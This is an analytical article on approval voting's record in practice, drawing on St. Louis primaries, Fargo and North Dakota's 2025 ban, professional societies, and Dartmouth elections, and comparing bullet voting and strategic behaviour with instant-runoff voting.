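This arrangement makes second place matter as much as first. Supporters of a candidate who is certain to reach the runoff can approve somebody else at no risk, which may decide whom their favourite faces. It also makes pushover voting easier than under IRV, because a St. Louis voter can approve both their favourite and the weak opponent instead of having to rank the weak opponent higher.

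*St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), from approval.vote, analyses all 34,945 ballots from the March 2025 mayoral primary. It reports that 67.2% of voters approved one candidate, 26.1% two, 6.3% three and 0.4% all four.

| Candidate | Voters who approved the candidate | Share of them who approved nobody else |
|---|---|---|
| Cara Spencer | 23,826 | 61.2% |
| Tishaura Jones, the mayor | 11,612 | 58.0% |
| Michael Butler | 8,701 | 15.6% |
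| Andrew Jones | 4,769 | 16.9% |

About nine in ten of the bullet votes went to the two leading candidates, and most people who approved a trailing candidate also approved someone else. The leader rule predicts roughly this pattern, but it would also appear if the leading candidates were simply more popular. An approval ballot doesn't show which candidate the voter liked most. Someone who approved Spencer and Butler may have favoured Butler and approved Spencer as the better of the two front-runners, or may have favoured Spencer and also liked Butler.

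The contest for second place gives a clearer indication. Mayor Tishaura Jones finished 2,911 approvals ahead of Butler, and Electorama, a site that stores ballot data, lists 14,588 ballots for Spencer alone. If one in five of those voters had also approved Butler, he would have taken Jones's place in the runoff, and Spencer would still have come first by a wide margin. Those who cared which opponent Spencer faced therefore had a reason to approve a second candidate. Some may have been content for her to face Jones, whom she beat by 64.1% to 35.8%, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri (2025)*. But protecting Spencer cannot have been a good reason for so many voters to approve only her, unless they badly underestimated her lead.

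Four years earlier, voters had approved slightly more candidates, 1.56 on average. Tishaura Jones led Spencer in that primary and won the runoff with 52%. KBIA's *6 takeaways from a landmark St. Louis election* (2021) judged that the same two would probably have advanced even if voters could have chosen only one candidate. The fall to 1.40 fits FairVote's expectation that voters will approve fewer candidates as they learn that a second approval can hurt their first choice. It also fits a race in which one candidate is far ahead, and two elections are too few to separate these explanations.

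Voters approved fewer candidates in most of the smaller contests. FairVote puts the average at 1.1 to 1.4 per voter in the 2021 ward races. For the 2025 comptroller primary, approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025) gives an average of 1.23, which means at least 77% of those who voted in the race approved only one candidate. They had little to gain by approving more, because two of the three candidates would advance and the third was more than 22 points behind.

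In three ward races in 2021, the candidate who came second in the primary won the runoff. In Ward 17, 69% of voters had approved the primary leader and 46% the eventual winner. FairVote concludes from these races that approval voting by itself could not identify the candidate who would win one-on-one. That is possible, but turnout was 30% higher in the April runoff, so the electorate had changed, and voters had had another month to compare the two candidates. If the same people in Ward 17 had voted both times without changing their minds, almost two thirds of those who had approved both candidates or neither would have had to prefer the eventual winner.

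Another criticism is that some groups of voters approve more candidates than others. FairVote cites the political scientist David Kimball, who found that voters in majority-White wards of St. Louis were more likely to approve several candidates than voters in majority-Black wards. FairVote infers that White voters probably had more say over who became a finalist. The advantage is smaller than the number of approvals suggests, because a ballot only helps approved candidates against unapproved ones. With four candidates, a ballot that approves one or three of them separates three pairs, and a ballot that approves two separates four. But a group that rarely approves a second candidate will still have less influence when its first choice is either safe or hopeless.

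### Why North Dakota banned approval voting

State legislators, not Fargo's voters, ended the city's use of approval voting. They first passed a ban in 2023, but Governor Doug Burgum vetoed it as "an egregious example of state overreach", according to MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026). Representative Ben Koppelman introduced another bill in 2025, and Governor Kelly Armstrong signed it that April. The law also bans ranked-choice voting, which nobody in the state was using. The conservative outlet The Federalist's *North Dakota Becomes 15th State To Prohibit Ranked-Choice Voting In Elections* (2025) quotes Armstrong as wanting a "consistent, efficient and easy-to-understand voter experience".

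Michael Howe, who oversees the state's elections, also argued for uniformity. Most of his written testimony attacked ranked-choice voting as confusing and slow to count. He acknowledged that approval voting had caused no problems in Fargo, according to Kiowa County Press.

Koppelman's own objections were closer to the dispute about strategy. He told the committee that approval voting could dilute support for a voter's chosen candidate. Candidates would respond either by encouraging bullet voting or by hiding their positions so as not to lose second and third approvals. He told MPR News that the winners "pander to the middle". The Center for Election Science expects the same attraction to the centre and counts it in approval voting's favour, so this part of the disagreement is about which candidates ought to win. Several Fargo residents replied that the 2024 election had given one seat to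 a conservative and the other to a liberal. [They were describing an office with no party labels.]

The misreported results also became an argument for the ban. One Fargo resident told the committee that approval voting had been a disaster because only 13.86% and 12.58% of voters had elected the top two commissioners in 2022. Those figures are shares of all approvals. Voters averaged 2.90 approvals per ballot, so the two commissioners were approved on about 40% and 37% of ballots.

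Fargo returned to plurality voting in June 2026. *North Dakota Election Results* gives Josh Boschee 46.7% of the 21,627 votes for mayor, more than any two of his four opponents combined. The two winning commissioners received 17.6% and 17.2% of all votes for commissioner, or about 31% and 30% of the number of people who voted for mayor. Winners had much higher shares under approval voting, but this doesn't prove that voters liked them better, because any candidate's share can rise when voters may support as many candidates as they like.

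### What a bullet vote means

Critics cite the large number of bullet votes as evidence that approval voting reverts to plurality. Ogren distinguishes between bullet votes that express the voter's honest opinion, those that are strategic, and those that are "dogmatic", meaning that the voter would support only one candidate whatever their preferences. Voters may also know too little about the other candidates to approve them, which is likely in a ward election with six names on the ballot.

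The Fargo polls show only roughly how many people voted strategically. FairVote reports that 30% of respondents said they did, but the same page also refers to a 2020 poll in which nearly a third of those who chose one candidate did so for strategic reasons. Since 60% of voters chose just one, that would be about 20% of all voters. Smith quotes Steven Hill, an IRV supporter, who gives a figure of 24% for those who approved one candidate because they feared hurting their favourite.

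IRV elections provide a useful comparison, because ranking a second candidate there can never hurt the first. FairVote's figures show that 29% of American IRV voters rank only one candidate. Habit, indifference, lack of information and some misunderstanding of the rule must account for most of these ballots. Bullet voting was far more common in St. Louis in 2025, at 67%, but strategy need not explain the whole difference. People can rank a candidate second merely because the others are worse, without wanting to approve them.

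Ballot records can show which candidates voters approved together, but not why. To learn why, researchers would have to ask the same voters how they rate each candidate, whether they know enough to judge, and who they think has a chance of winning. In a single-winner election, a voter in any of the following cases would approve only A.

| Ratings of A, B and C out of 10 | Expected front-runners | Likely explanation |
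|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0 | A and C | Strong preference for A |
| 10, don't know, don't know | Don't know | Lack of information |
| 10, 8, 0 | A and B | Strategy |
| 10, 8, 0 | B and C | Habit or a mistake |

Even the third voter might have high standards. An experiment could help settle this by randomly assigning voters to see different accurate polls before they vote. If voters who learn that A and B lead approve B less often than those who learn that B and C lead, they are responding strategically. The 2016 American survey collected honest ratings, but its respondents had no election to influence.

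### Scientific societies and Dartmouth

Private organisations have used approval voting for longer than cities have. In the 1980s, it spread among scientific societies, some of whose members studied it. *An Experiment in Approval Voting* describes the 1985 election of The Institute of Management Sciences, in which members received an experimental approval ballot along with the official plurality ballot. The approval ballots would have changed the winner in two of the three contests. The Institute adopted approval voting, as did the Mathematical Association of America, the American Mathematical Society and the American Statistical Association.

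The largest adopter was the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had about 300,000 members. Its board chose approval voting in 1987, partly to keep the board's own nominees from splitting the vote against candidates who entered by petition. The board dropped the rule in 2002. Its executive director, Daniel Senese, said that few members were using the extra approvals and that the organisation no longer needed them. Critics take this as proof that approval voters end up bullet voting, but it is poor evidence that IEEE members did so strategically, because members of a professional society often know little about the candidates.

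Dartmouth College in New Hampshire had more contentious elections, in which alumni used approval voting to choose some of the trustees. The Alumni Council nominated three candidates for a vacancy, other alumni could stand by petition, and petition candidates won four seats between 2004 and 2007. Opponents of approval voting argued that too few alumni approved more than one candidate, so the three official nominees split the majority between them. In 2009, alumni voted by 82% to 18% to replace approval voting with one vote per person. The reform also reduced the number of official nominees, which was necessary because plurality voting makes vote splitting worse. If the opponents were right about how people had voted, the Dartmouth elections are a real example of the problem behind the Burr dilemma.

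Dartmouth's students separately used approval voting to elect their student president, and abandoned it before the 2017 election. FairVote attributes the change to a series of winners with less than 40% support, and reports that more than 90% of voters in similar elections at the University of Colorado typically chose only one candidate. Supporters can fairly answer that no rule guarantees majority support when more than two candidates run, as Hamlin points out in discussing Fargo. But the low shares do show that many students saw no reason to approve more than one candidate.

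### Score voting's missing record

No government appears to have used score voting in a binding election for a single public office, so claims about how well it performs depend on theory, simulations and surveys. Its main strategic question, which remains open, is how many voters would still use the middle grades, as respondents to the 2016 survey did, once parties had advised their supporters and an office was at stake.

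Approval voting is score voting with two grades, so the elections in Fargo and St. Louis are the closest substitutes for score elections. If all score voters exaggerated by giving only the highest and lowest grades, their ballots would resemble the ones in those cities, including the bullet votes. But approval elections can't show how many people would choose a middle grade, and the high satisfaction that simulations predict for honest score voting depends on how many do.

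### A small record beside a large one

The website approval.vote covers 38 approval races, with an average of 1.3 approvals per ballot. FairVote had counted more than 500 American IRV elections by 2022, and Australia has used IRV for national elections for over a century. The approval record is smaller and less varied. It comes mostly from nonpartisan contests in two cities, and the St. Louis races were first rounds. Among the best-known approval elections that Clelland lists, only Fargo's 2022 mayoral race filled a single seat without a runoff. Mahoney won it with twice as many approvals as anyone else, so strategy could hardly have changed the result.

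Approval voting has had no failure as well known as Burlington or Alaska, but that doesn't show that it is safer. IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in about 1% of the American elections that went beyond the first round. A rule that failed just as often would get through 38 elections without a failure about two thirds of the time. Such failures are also harder to detect under approval voting, because a voter who approves two candidates doesn't record which is better. A Condorcet winner could lose an approval election without the official record showing it.

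IRV's extensive record shows that officials can run IRV elections on a large scale and that visible failures are rare. It doesn't prove that IRV is the better rule either, because it doesn't show what would have happened under approval voting with the same voters, candidates and campaigns. There has not yet been a close public election for a single seat under approval voting, with three strong candidates and no second round, in which researchers also asked voters to rank the candidates.
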